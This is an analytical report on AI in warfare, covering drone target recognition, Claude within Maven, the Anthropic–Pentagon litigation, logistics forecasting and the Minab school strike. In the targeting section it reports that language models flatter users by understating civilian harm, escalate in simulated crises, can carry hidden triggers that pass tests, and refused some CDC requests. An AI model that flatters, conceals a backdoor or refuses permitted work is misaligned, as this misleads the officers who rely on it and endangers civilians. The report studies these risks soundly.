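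The pressure is most visible in air defence. The manufacturer SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptor drones a month but finds it harder to train enough pilots, according to a New York Times report reproduced by Low (2026) in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. In a SkyFall demonstration, software marked a replica of a Russian Shahed attack drone with a green square long before the pilot could have seen it. The pilot flew closer until the replica's shape was clear, told the software to follow it and let go of the controls, then pressed a button to strike. DroneXL (2026) reports that a rival system from the start-up MaXon, which needs an operator to press two buttons, made its first confirmed combat interceptions on 8 June 2026.

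Automating the flying could help keep people in charge of the decision. If 300 Shaheds crossed a region in an hour and each interception occupied one of 30 pilots for 15 minutes, the pilots could attempt 120 interceptions and would have to leave the other 180 drones. If software did the flying and an operator needed two minutes to check and authorise each target, the same 30 people could handle all 300 in 20 minutes. A raid of 900 would take them the full hour, and a larger one would push them to spend less than two minutes on each target. SkyFall is already testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack.

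SkyFall used the same demonstration to test software on people, where mistakes matter more than they do with uncrewed drones. Staff walked around a clearing pretending to be Russians, and the system locked on to one of them and waited for the pilot's order. The report calls human confirmation "an ethical, rather than a technological, limitation". But it also says that telling friendly troops from enemies remains a major challenge, and if the software can't do that reliably, the limitation is technological too.

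### A front line with few civilians

Much of the fighting takes place in what soldiers call the kill zone, a strip miles wide where drones can attack anyone who moves. Few civilians remain there, so crude target recognition can produce acceptable results. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told The Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian.

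A drone that recognised trucks perfectly and attacked the first one it found would choose wrongly in two of every 100 attacks on a road where 98% of the trucks were military. Outside a town where only 10% were military, the same software would choose wrongly 90 times in 100. A success rate measured in the kill zone is therefore almost useless for predicting how the drone will perform in a city. Even in the kill zone, the law protects medics, the wounded and soldiers who surrender, and a drone told to attack any target it finds may not recognise any of them.

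Ukraine's allies may find it easier to obtain its data than to learn from its experience. Ukraine's Avenger Labs programme lets companies from allied countries train models on its videos in exchange for the resulting models, and about 20 companies had expressed interest by May 2026. Some of the footage shows how people run or hide as a drone closes in. A model trained on it could learn to associate running and hiding with soldiers, though frightened civilians would do the same.

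## Language models in targeting and the dispute over Claude

Much of what an intelligence staff knows about a target is in words: intercepted messages, informants' reports, old assessments and notes in the target folder. US forces use large language models to work through this material. The best documented is Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, which according to CSIS was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic went to court against the Pentagon in a dispute over whether a supplier may limit what armed forces do with its product.

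### What a language model adds to Maven

Palantir connects language models to Maven Smart System through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own data and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions that run on a language model.

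Suppose the staff hold two hundred reports on the warehouse beside the clinic. An analyst who searches them for "warehouse" will miss the ones that refer to it only as "the co-op". With a language model, the analyst can ask who has delivered anything to the building since March and get a paragraph in seconds. Sean Batir, formerly the chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also process thousands of computer vision detections and identify patterns across time. For example, a model might find that lorries visit the yard only on Tuesday nights. Batir said the models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

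A software agent is a language model that uses other programs to carry out a series of steps. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. If an agent searched the files, compared candidate sites and drafted a nomination, the analyst would be left to judge the finished product. It is not publicly known whether US staff let agents do all of this in real operations.

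The unnamed NGA official who claimed a tenfold gain in daily targets from computer vision credited language models with a further fivefold gain, again without giving data. Cukor estimated that analysis once took only 3 per cent of staff time, or three hours for a target that took 100. A tenfold gain followed by a fivefold one would cut the total for that target to two hours. If both estimates are right and the staff is no larger, people now spend at least a third less time analysing each target, even if collecting the data takes no time. Both estimates are rough, and the software may do some of the analysis well, but a gain that large is hard to explain by relief from clerical work alone.

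### Claude in Iran and Venezuela

Three appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 in connection with various military operations, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). CSIS cites press reports that US forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. CSIS dates the capture to February 2026, but it took place on 3 January, and the reports about Claude followed in February.

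Much less is certain about what staff asked Claude to do in either operation. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on to Maven, because the parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps to coordinate the other modules. The Washington Post reported that "AI tools" were helping to pick targets in Iran. Both accounts can be true, since Maven contains many AI tools besides Claude. The distinction between recommending targets and coordinating modules may also matter little in practice, because if an officer asks Claude which of forty sites best fits the commander's guidance, the answer is a recommendation even if another module supplied the list.

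The litigation has produced some firmer evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin recounts a complaint by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. Lin names neither the operation nor the vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon before 27 February that the company had no objection to that use, so the operation came before the Iran campaign, which began on 28 February. The dates are consistent with the Maduro raid, but it is an inference that the raid was the operation in question.

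### Errors in a well-written summary

If computer vision labels a farm lorry as a launcher, the analyst can check the label by looking at the image. A false sentence in a language model's summary is harder to catch because it reads just like the true ones around it, so the analyst has to check it against the source documents.

The model's answers about the two hundred reports on the warehouse could mislead the staff in several ways. The model might write that rocket motors arrived on 12 March, when the reports record a delivery that day but not what was in it. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "What is the warehouse used for?" may bring up fertiliser and seed, whereas "What shows that the warehouse stores rocket motors?" invites a list of evidence for one side. A summary can also drop a caveat, so that "one informant of unknown reliability believes the motors are still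 there" becomes "the motors are still there".

Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a model that understates civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. An officer who types that the commander wants the warehouse on tonight's list has told the model which answer would be welcome. This makes a language model a poor second opinion, since it may repeat the view it was supposed to test.

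Rosen and Anderson-Samways include sycophancy among the failures seen in experiments on the most advanced models. They also cite research in which such models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises when time was short. They give no error rates, and simulating a nuclear crisis is very different from summarising informants' reports. There is thus much stronger evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur in targeting. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the results with human responses, but Lin's account of the tests includes no scores.

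Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Suppose a model drops an important caveat from one report in fifty, a hypothetical rate, so that a summary of two hundred reports omits four caveats. If the software links every sentence to its source, an analyst can check ten sentences in half an hour and will probably find the delivery the model invented, but that check will not reveal a missing caveat. Reading all the reports at three minutes each would take ten hours, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Reading twenty at random would take an hour, with only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four reports whose caveats were dropped.

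### Two limits and a deadline

Anthropic supplied the military under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than its commercial one. For example, the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

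That autumn, while discussing a new deployment of Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated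 Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Iran campaign began a day later. If the press reports are right, US forces used Claude in the campaign's opening weeks, just after Hegseth had declared Anthropic a security risk. Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, when Anthropic received the formal letter and Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft terms, "I think we are very close here."

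### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company didn't meet the definition in the first statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael. By the time of the August ruling, government lawyers had backed away from his claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

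The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the second statute. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

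The case depended largely on how the judges read the word "manipulate" in the second statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The majority read it as not implying a bad motive, and so considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in dissent, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

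The rulings conflict partly because the statutes are worded differently, but the courts also disagree about free speech. Lin found retaliation, and the appeals majority rejected that claim. Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough for targeting.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude.

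The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir markets its software as able to work with any model, so Sankar had an interest in making this claim. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

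### What a supplier can see and change

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor for use on a classified network, the company cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model stays unchanged until a new one replaces it. The government version of Claude includes a safeguard that assigns a risk score to each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything.

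Anthropic's two limits were therefore only promises in a contract. If an officer had connected Claude to a drone that chose its own targets, the company would have found out only if somebody told it. The risk scores might be more useful to an inspector inside the Pentagon with access to them, who could pull the highest-scoring prompts and ask what the users were doing. No public evidence shows that anyone does this.

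A supplier has more influence before delivery, when it trains the model to refuse some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In wartime, a refusal could do more harm. According to Parloff (2026), the government argued in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that guardrails it did not know about could endanger troops and civilians.

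Lin found no explanation in the government's record of why its own testing would fail to expose hidden biases. The government has a reasonable answer in research cited by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, which suggests that a model can behave normally in tests but act against its operators when a particular trigger appears, and that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures. That is a good reason for caution with every supplier's models, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out the supplier that had stated its restrictions openly.

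### Whether a supplier should set limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability for war, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither has the same power over a company's executives. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the military and not to a technology company, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Michael also gave the court a practical example, saying that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander with missiles on the way cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone. If one company may rule out autonomous weapons, another could also refuse to help defend a particular ally.

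Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". In his view, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. An engine maker can refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude without taking control of military decisions, because the customer can buy another engine. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it appears to.

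The two limits should be treated differently. A limit based on reliability is a technical warning that tests can confirm or refute, and it should lapse once a model passes them. The limit on surveillance rests largely on a judgement about what a democracy should allow, and Congress has a much better claim than Anthropic to make that judgement. Until Congress acts, though, removing the company's limit would leave surveillance restricted only by laws that Amodei considers out of date.

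### Strikes that the limits would not have touched

A ban on fully autonomous weapons does little to restrict strikes that software recommends and a person approves. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar objects that Anthropic's position treats the mere presence of a person who authorises an attack as the main safeguard. Applying the contract terms to four possible uses of a language model can test this objection.

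| Use of the model | Under Anthropic's two limits | Under "any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises 200 reports on the warehouse for an analyst | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ranks forty sites, and an officer approves each in 20 seconds | Apparently allowed | Allowed if the attacks are lawful |
| Sends out strike orders unless a commander vetoes them in time | Disputable | Allowed if the attacks are lawful |
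| Selects and attacks targets with no further human decision | Prohibited | Allowed if the attacks are lawful |

Anthropic's limits change nothing in the first two rows, which resemble most of what officials and soldiers have described in Iran and Gaza. Anthropic doesn't dispute this. Amodei said in February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Villar is right that the limits would do nothing for a family whose home an officer approved for bombing after glancing at a ranked list.

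An analyst with the original reports and enough time can recover the context needed to judge a target, so Villar goes too far in arguing that systems that generate target profiles keep operators from it. Villar accepts that people can exercise real judgement when software only presents the information it has gathered. A language model's summary falls between these two kinds of system, because the model presents information but also leaves some of it out.

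The last row still matters because a person who approves strikes carelessly might at least notice something odd about one of them, whereas nobody can do so once the model attacks by itself. The third row would be the hardest to enforce. The reported new US doctrine, under which a commander supervises AI-generated recommendations and can veto them, may belong in that row. Somebody would have to decide whether it counts as autonomous warfare, and Anthropic could not see it happening.

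### The replacement suppliers

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, according to CSIS. SpaceX's models come from xAI, the AI company it now owns. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements for Claude.

Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in every such contract, so these agreements presumably contain it. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI's agreement reportedly also includes a "safety layer." Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was writing about a rival that had announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. If OpenAI's technical safeguard can block requests,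 it could in principle do more than Anthropic's contractual terms did. Whether it can block them would depend on who controls the settings.

Michael has said that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single AI supplier. Having several models available reduces the effect of a failure or refusal by any one of them, but it also reduces the effect of a supplier's objections. Changing models also makes review harder. Analysts who had learned which of Claude's summaries to distrust now have to learn where its replacement is unreliable, and results from testing Claude don't carry over to the new model.

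The Pentagon could use the same contracts to improve oversight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that it buy only models that produce a readable record of their reasoning and whose makers state the limits of what outsiders can interpret. Such a record could help a lawyer trace a sentence about the warehouse to the report it came from, provided the record accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

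## AI in military logistics and planning

An air force that plans to hit a warehouse beside a clinic with a small bomb at night needs a working aircraft, enough fuel, a qualified crew and the right bomb at the right base. Most of the people who arrange this never see a target. Armed forces are now buying AI for logistics and planning too, including software that predicts engine failures, forecasts fuel use, routes convoys and drafts orders. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that the department was extending Maven to supply chains, force readiness and budgets. He said the Iran war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations based on a 90-day picture of its munitions.

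### Predicting what will break

Mechanics traditionally replace a part on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. Predictive maintenance software collects sensor readings and repair records, learns which sensor patterns preceded past failures, and alerts mechanics when similar ones appear. PANDA, the US Air Force's official predictive maintenance system, had spread to 16 types of aircraft by 2023 and routinely produced more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to the service's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit earns Air Force System of Record designation*.

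Old aircraft suit AI failure prediction because the Air Force has decades of repair records for them. Software already helps maintain the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and officials expect to add AI tools for the B-52 bomber within a year. Most other projects are still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026).

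There is little evidence that predictive maintenance helps. In 2022, officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that it had possibly prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets. But GAO concluded in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services generally lacked metrics to evaluate the results, 20 years after the Pentagon's first policy on predictive maintenance. GAO made 16 recommendations, eight of them about measuring and monitoring results. By January 2026, only the Navy had carried out its two of those eight, and the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force had not yet shown GAO how they would tell whether the predictions work.

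*Stop Saying "AI"* points out that data may be lost when an aircraft crashes at sea, so a maintenance model trained on the surviving records may learn least about the worst failures. The paper also warns that such a model may perform poorly in war, when the enemy changes how aircraft fly or commanders order only basic repairs for machines they expect to lose soon. Unlike an analyst reviewing a target, a maintainer who doubts an alert can open the engine and look.

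### Forecasting and moving supplies

The simplest supply forecast divides the stock by the rate of use. The rate is hard to predict because it changes with the weather, the terrain and the enemy. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, a U.S. Army article on the service's new command network, gives the example of a commander who reads that Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours and sees a suggested location for the resupply. Gallatin, a software company with an Army contract, sells a program called Navigator that forecasts the use of every class of supply, from ammunition to medical stores, and tracks convoys on a map, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*.

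The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is meant to flag shortages across the US military services, identify places where a single disruption would hold up several kinds of supply, and recommend remedies. It uses logistics data from the services and from commands such as the one that runs military transport. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded two contracts for prototypes in January 2026. Logisticians at four large organisations, including Northern Command and the Defense Logistics Agency, are testing the tool until at least March 2027. Its recommendations go to planners and senior leaders, who presumably decide whether to follow them.

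Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command said in Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026) that a military AI tool can assess a blocked port or rail line in seconds, while people with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. No measured results for the tool are public. Toomey also said that it works "without human bias". He is right that people who have worked hard on a plan want it to be chosen, and software that lists the plan's drawbacks could help. But the data record what people did in the past, so a depot that hoarded batteries can look like one that needed them.

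Commercial logistics methods are harder to apply when supplies must move under attack. CSET compares the task to the scheduling that UPS and Amazon do every day, but acknowledges that UPS does not deliver off-road or in contested areas. The Army is developing routing tools for those conditions. Efficient routes are also predictable, so an enemy can plan an ambush for a convoy that takes the best road every morning.

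### Drafting and comparing plans

Staff planning is closer to the use of force than logistics is. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI, applies language models to campaign planning and to allocating resources across a theatre, initially for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe. The Pacific command planned to try it in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

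The Air Force has published figures from its planning experiments, known as DASH. In the second experiment, participants had to find ways to strike a set of targets with an assigned mix of aircraft and weapons. People produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as fast per option. Not all of the software's options were viable, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

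The software performed better in the third experiment, in which seven development teams, six of them from industry, worked with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated conflict. It took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, and produced plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

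The result is striking, but it compares the best tool with typical human performance. The organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully model them. One participant called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions", a good start for a person to build on. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, did not list harm to civilians among the factors the tools considered, so it is unclear whether a plan that endangered a town could count as valid.

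The Air Force says people still make the final decision. If each plan has a 97 per cent chance of being sound, about one in four batches of ten will contain at least one bad plan. Reviewers have to stay alert for it even after three good batches.

### Chatbots for the whole workforce

General-purpose chatbots reach far more people than any logistics program. The Pentagon launched its chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth told staff at the launch that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day". Some staff first learned of the portal from a pop-up, which at least one Army office suspected came from a hacker. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, and by then the portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,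 2026).

Staff can use the new chatbots for sensitive but unclassified information, a category that includes much of the paperwork in personnel, contracting and logistics. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had also built 100,000 agents on the portal by April 2026. Each user chooses the input and is often the only person who checks the output.

The main claimed benefit is saved time. Emil Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another official said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for such a report and called the result its best in five years, but the team was judging its own work. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that the quality of the output remains unproven.

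*Stop Saying "AI"* warns that a chatbot summarising rules may replace a legal term with one that means nearly the same in ordinary English but something different in law. The paper calls language models "highly risky" even for back-office tasks. That description seems too strong for a routine email but is reasonable for a supply return. If a clerk asks a chatbot to total the ammunition held by six units and the chatbot omits one unit, the wrong total can enter a forecast that nobody associates with a chatbot.

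### The argument for looking beyond targeting

In a July 2026 study, CSET argues that armed forces have much to gain from using AI for decisions other than choosing targets. Maven helps artillery fire sooner, so the guns will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up. Planners have to take into account the stocks at many sites, expected firing, available lorries and road conditions, and they do much of this by voice, email and chat. CSET proposes software that would keep a draft ammunition order up to date for a commander to review and send.

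The study's other case is the cycle for planning air strikes, which takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flights. One of its authors saw this delay frustrate General Tommy Franks often in Iraq in 2003. CSET thinks software could cut the time it takes to allocate aircraft to missions from 12 to 18 hours to perhaps a few. Neither proposed system exists yet. Both would support strikes, one by supplying the guns and the other by scheduling the bombers, so they are more closely tied to targeting than the study's title, *Beyond Targeting*, implies.

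CSET considers access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software. It gives the example of a target that requires four missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two suitable jets and two free pilots, but only the squadron knows whether those pilots are qualified to fire the missile. Units treat such facts as local administrative records, and planning software without access to them could assign unqualified pilots.

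Better data could also protect civilians. Staff at different headquarters often work from separate copies of the target list and the no-strike list. If new intelligence leads staff to move a building to the no-strike list, someone with an old copy may still plan to bomb it. Software that keeps a single current record would prevent that. But it would also make it easier to add targets after the list closes, 36 hours before the strikes, leaving less time to vet them.

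The study recommends several safeguards:

- giving language models narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of an order that allies are allowed to see
- designing displays that discourage automation bias
- training and certifying operators
- testing the software continuously, and retraining both the models and the people
- sending data and evaluation specialists to the major commands

These are sensible, but CSET concedes that armed forces generally lack ways to warn users when an AI output is likely to be wrong. It also warns that leaders impressed by fast software may cut the time and people that difficult judgements still need. Yet it recommends deploying AI tools in command centres during real operations so that the tools improve. This deployment is easier to defend for an ammunition order, which someone can check against a count of the shells, than for a list of the next day's air strikes.

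### An invented shortage of small bombs

In a hypothetical case, an air base holds 50 small guided bombs, and the next delivery is due in ten days. Forecasting software predicts that the base will use four a day. The software was trained on data from the past month, when most targets were in open country and crews mainly dropped larger bombs. Then the fighting moves into towns, and crews use ten small bombs a day.

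| End of day | Small bombs left, forecast | Small bombs left, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 40 |
| 2 | 42 | 30 |
| 4 | 34 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 |

The base's stock reports arrive late, and nobody reacts until the small bombs have run out. An emergency delivery takes three days, during which commanders approve eight strikes near homes, including one on the warehouse beside the clinic. Each strike would be expected to kill one civilian with a small bomb, but four with the larger bomb still in stock. The expected total rises from eight civilian deaths to 32, although the analysts identified every target correctly and the casualty estimates were accurate.

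Several parts of this example resemble real practice. According to CSET, Army units' supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and air units commonly promise a set number of flights a day with a standard load of weapons, so planners start from what is already available. In the planning sequence Defense One describes, a specialist matches targets with available munitions before a lawyer advises the commander. The lawyer may therefore see only the options the shortage has left. Israeli officers described a deliberate policy of using unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones. A bad forecast could push planners towards a similar choice without anyone intending it.

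### Which checks would catch it

The best chance to catch the error is before the fighting moves. An operations officer who saw the forecast would know that the next targets were in towns and that crews would need more small bombs. CSET's proposal would do part of this check by forecasting ammunition needs from planned targets as well as from the pace of operations. Connecting logistics to targeting software could prevent this mistake, but an error in the target list would then also distort the supply plan.

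The next check, a daily count, would catch the error. If someone noticed at the end of day two that the base had 30 bombs instead of 42 and ordered more, the new bombs would arrive at the end of day five, just as the stock ran out. If the reports were two days late, the base would have no bombs for two days.

The casualty estimate would show the greater danger to civilians but not its cause. If the command's threshold for referring a strike upwards were ten expected deaths, a strike with an estimate of four would not be referred. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a better case, in which the software shows the officer that the available munition has a larger blast radius and updates the estimate. The officer can then weigh the additional harm against the risk that the target escapes. In the invented case, the commander also needs to know that smaller bombs will arrive in three days. The commander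 could probably delay a strike on the warehouse that long, but not a strike on a moving launcher.

The legal duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible, and using a weapon that is not at the base is hard to call feasible. A shortage of less harmful weapons can therefore make a more harmful strike lawful, unless waiting is feasible. If a supply forecast caused the shortage, investigators would probably not find out. Airwars found that US civilian-harm assessments did not examine the technology behind the choice of target, and a supply forecast is further removed from the strike.

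### How much review a supply forecast needs

Most logistics software deserves lighter review than software that nominates targets. A false alert about a fuel pump may waste an hour of a mechanic's time, and surplus blankets can go to another unit. Reviewing every spare-parts forecast as closely as a strike would also take up the time of people who could be checking strikes. *Stop Saying "AI"* argues for judging each system by what it is and how people use it, and says tools such as automated aerial refuelling will probably raise mainly technical questions.

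Errors that are easy to correct justify lighter review only if someone notices them in time. In the invented case, a correction on day two would have required a phone call and an early delivery, but the error was corrected on day five, too late for eight strikes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not require anyone to test the forecasting program, because it is not a weapon.

Forces could sort these tools by what happens when they are wrong. Forecasts of precision munitions, the records behind no-strike lists and predictions about parts that keep an aircraft in the air deserve independent checks and regular comparison with what happened, while forecasts of blanket supplies do not. The weapons planner could also record in the target folder which weapon would have been the first choice, why it was unavailable and when more would arrive. A few lines would let a commander see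 that a supply problem had made the strike more dangerous.

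## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike was the deadliest known error of a targeting process that used Maven, and it began with an out-of-date record of the building. The United States has not accepted responsibility. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Much of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials and satellite images.

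### The morning of 28 February

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., and state media announced at 10.15 that schools were closing, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Staff in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children. Many of the bereaved parents said half an hour or less passed between the first notice and the strike, according to the incident record Airwars (2026) compiled from 225 sources. One teacher, Nasim Neyestani, had started calling parents on her own initiative, and 14 of her 22 pupils left in time. The school sent her and the other eight to the prayer room because it seemed safer. A missile hit the prayer room and killed all nine, while her classroom stayed mostly intact.

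The provincial governor put the strike at 10.45 (Amnesty International, 2026), but witnesses in Airwars's record put it between about 11.16 and 11.20. The later time is more likely, since one mother recalled that the school phoned at 11.08 and that the missile struck as her husband arrived at 11.20. He and their daughter died.

Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. A teacher standing in the yard described two, less than a minute apart. Iran's Education Ministry and the Los Angeles Times reported three, and the Associated Press could not verify any number. Missiles were also hitting the naval base next door, so people further away may have counted one of those.

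The evidence on who fired them is much firmer. Munitions experts who work with Airwars identified fragments in photographs from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile. Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk hitting the base, with smoke already rising near the school. Israel is not known to have Tomahawks, and US officials have offered no evidence for President Trump's suggestion that Iran might have them. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided weapons and that these had not gone astray. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by The Business Standard. That pattern suggests somebody had planned an attack on each building, including the school.

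Reported death tolls vary more than they need to. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a figure of at least 175 in March, and that figure is still common in the Western press.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Turse, March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | reports differ |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated October | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |

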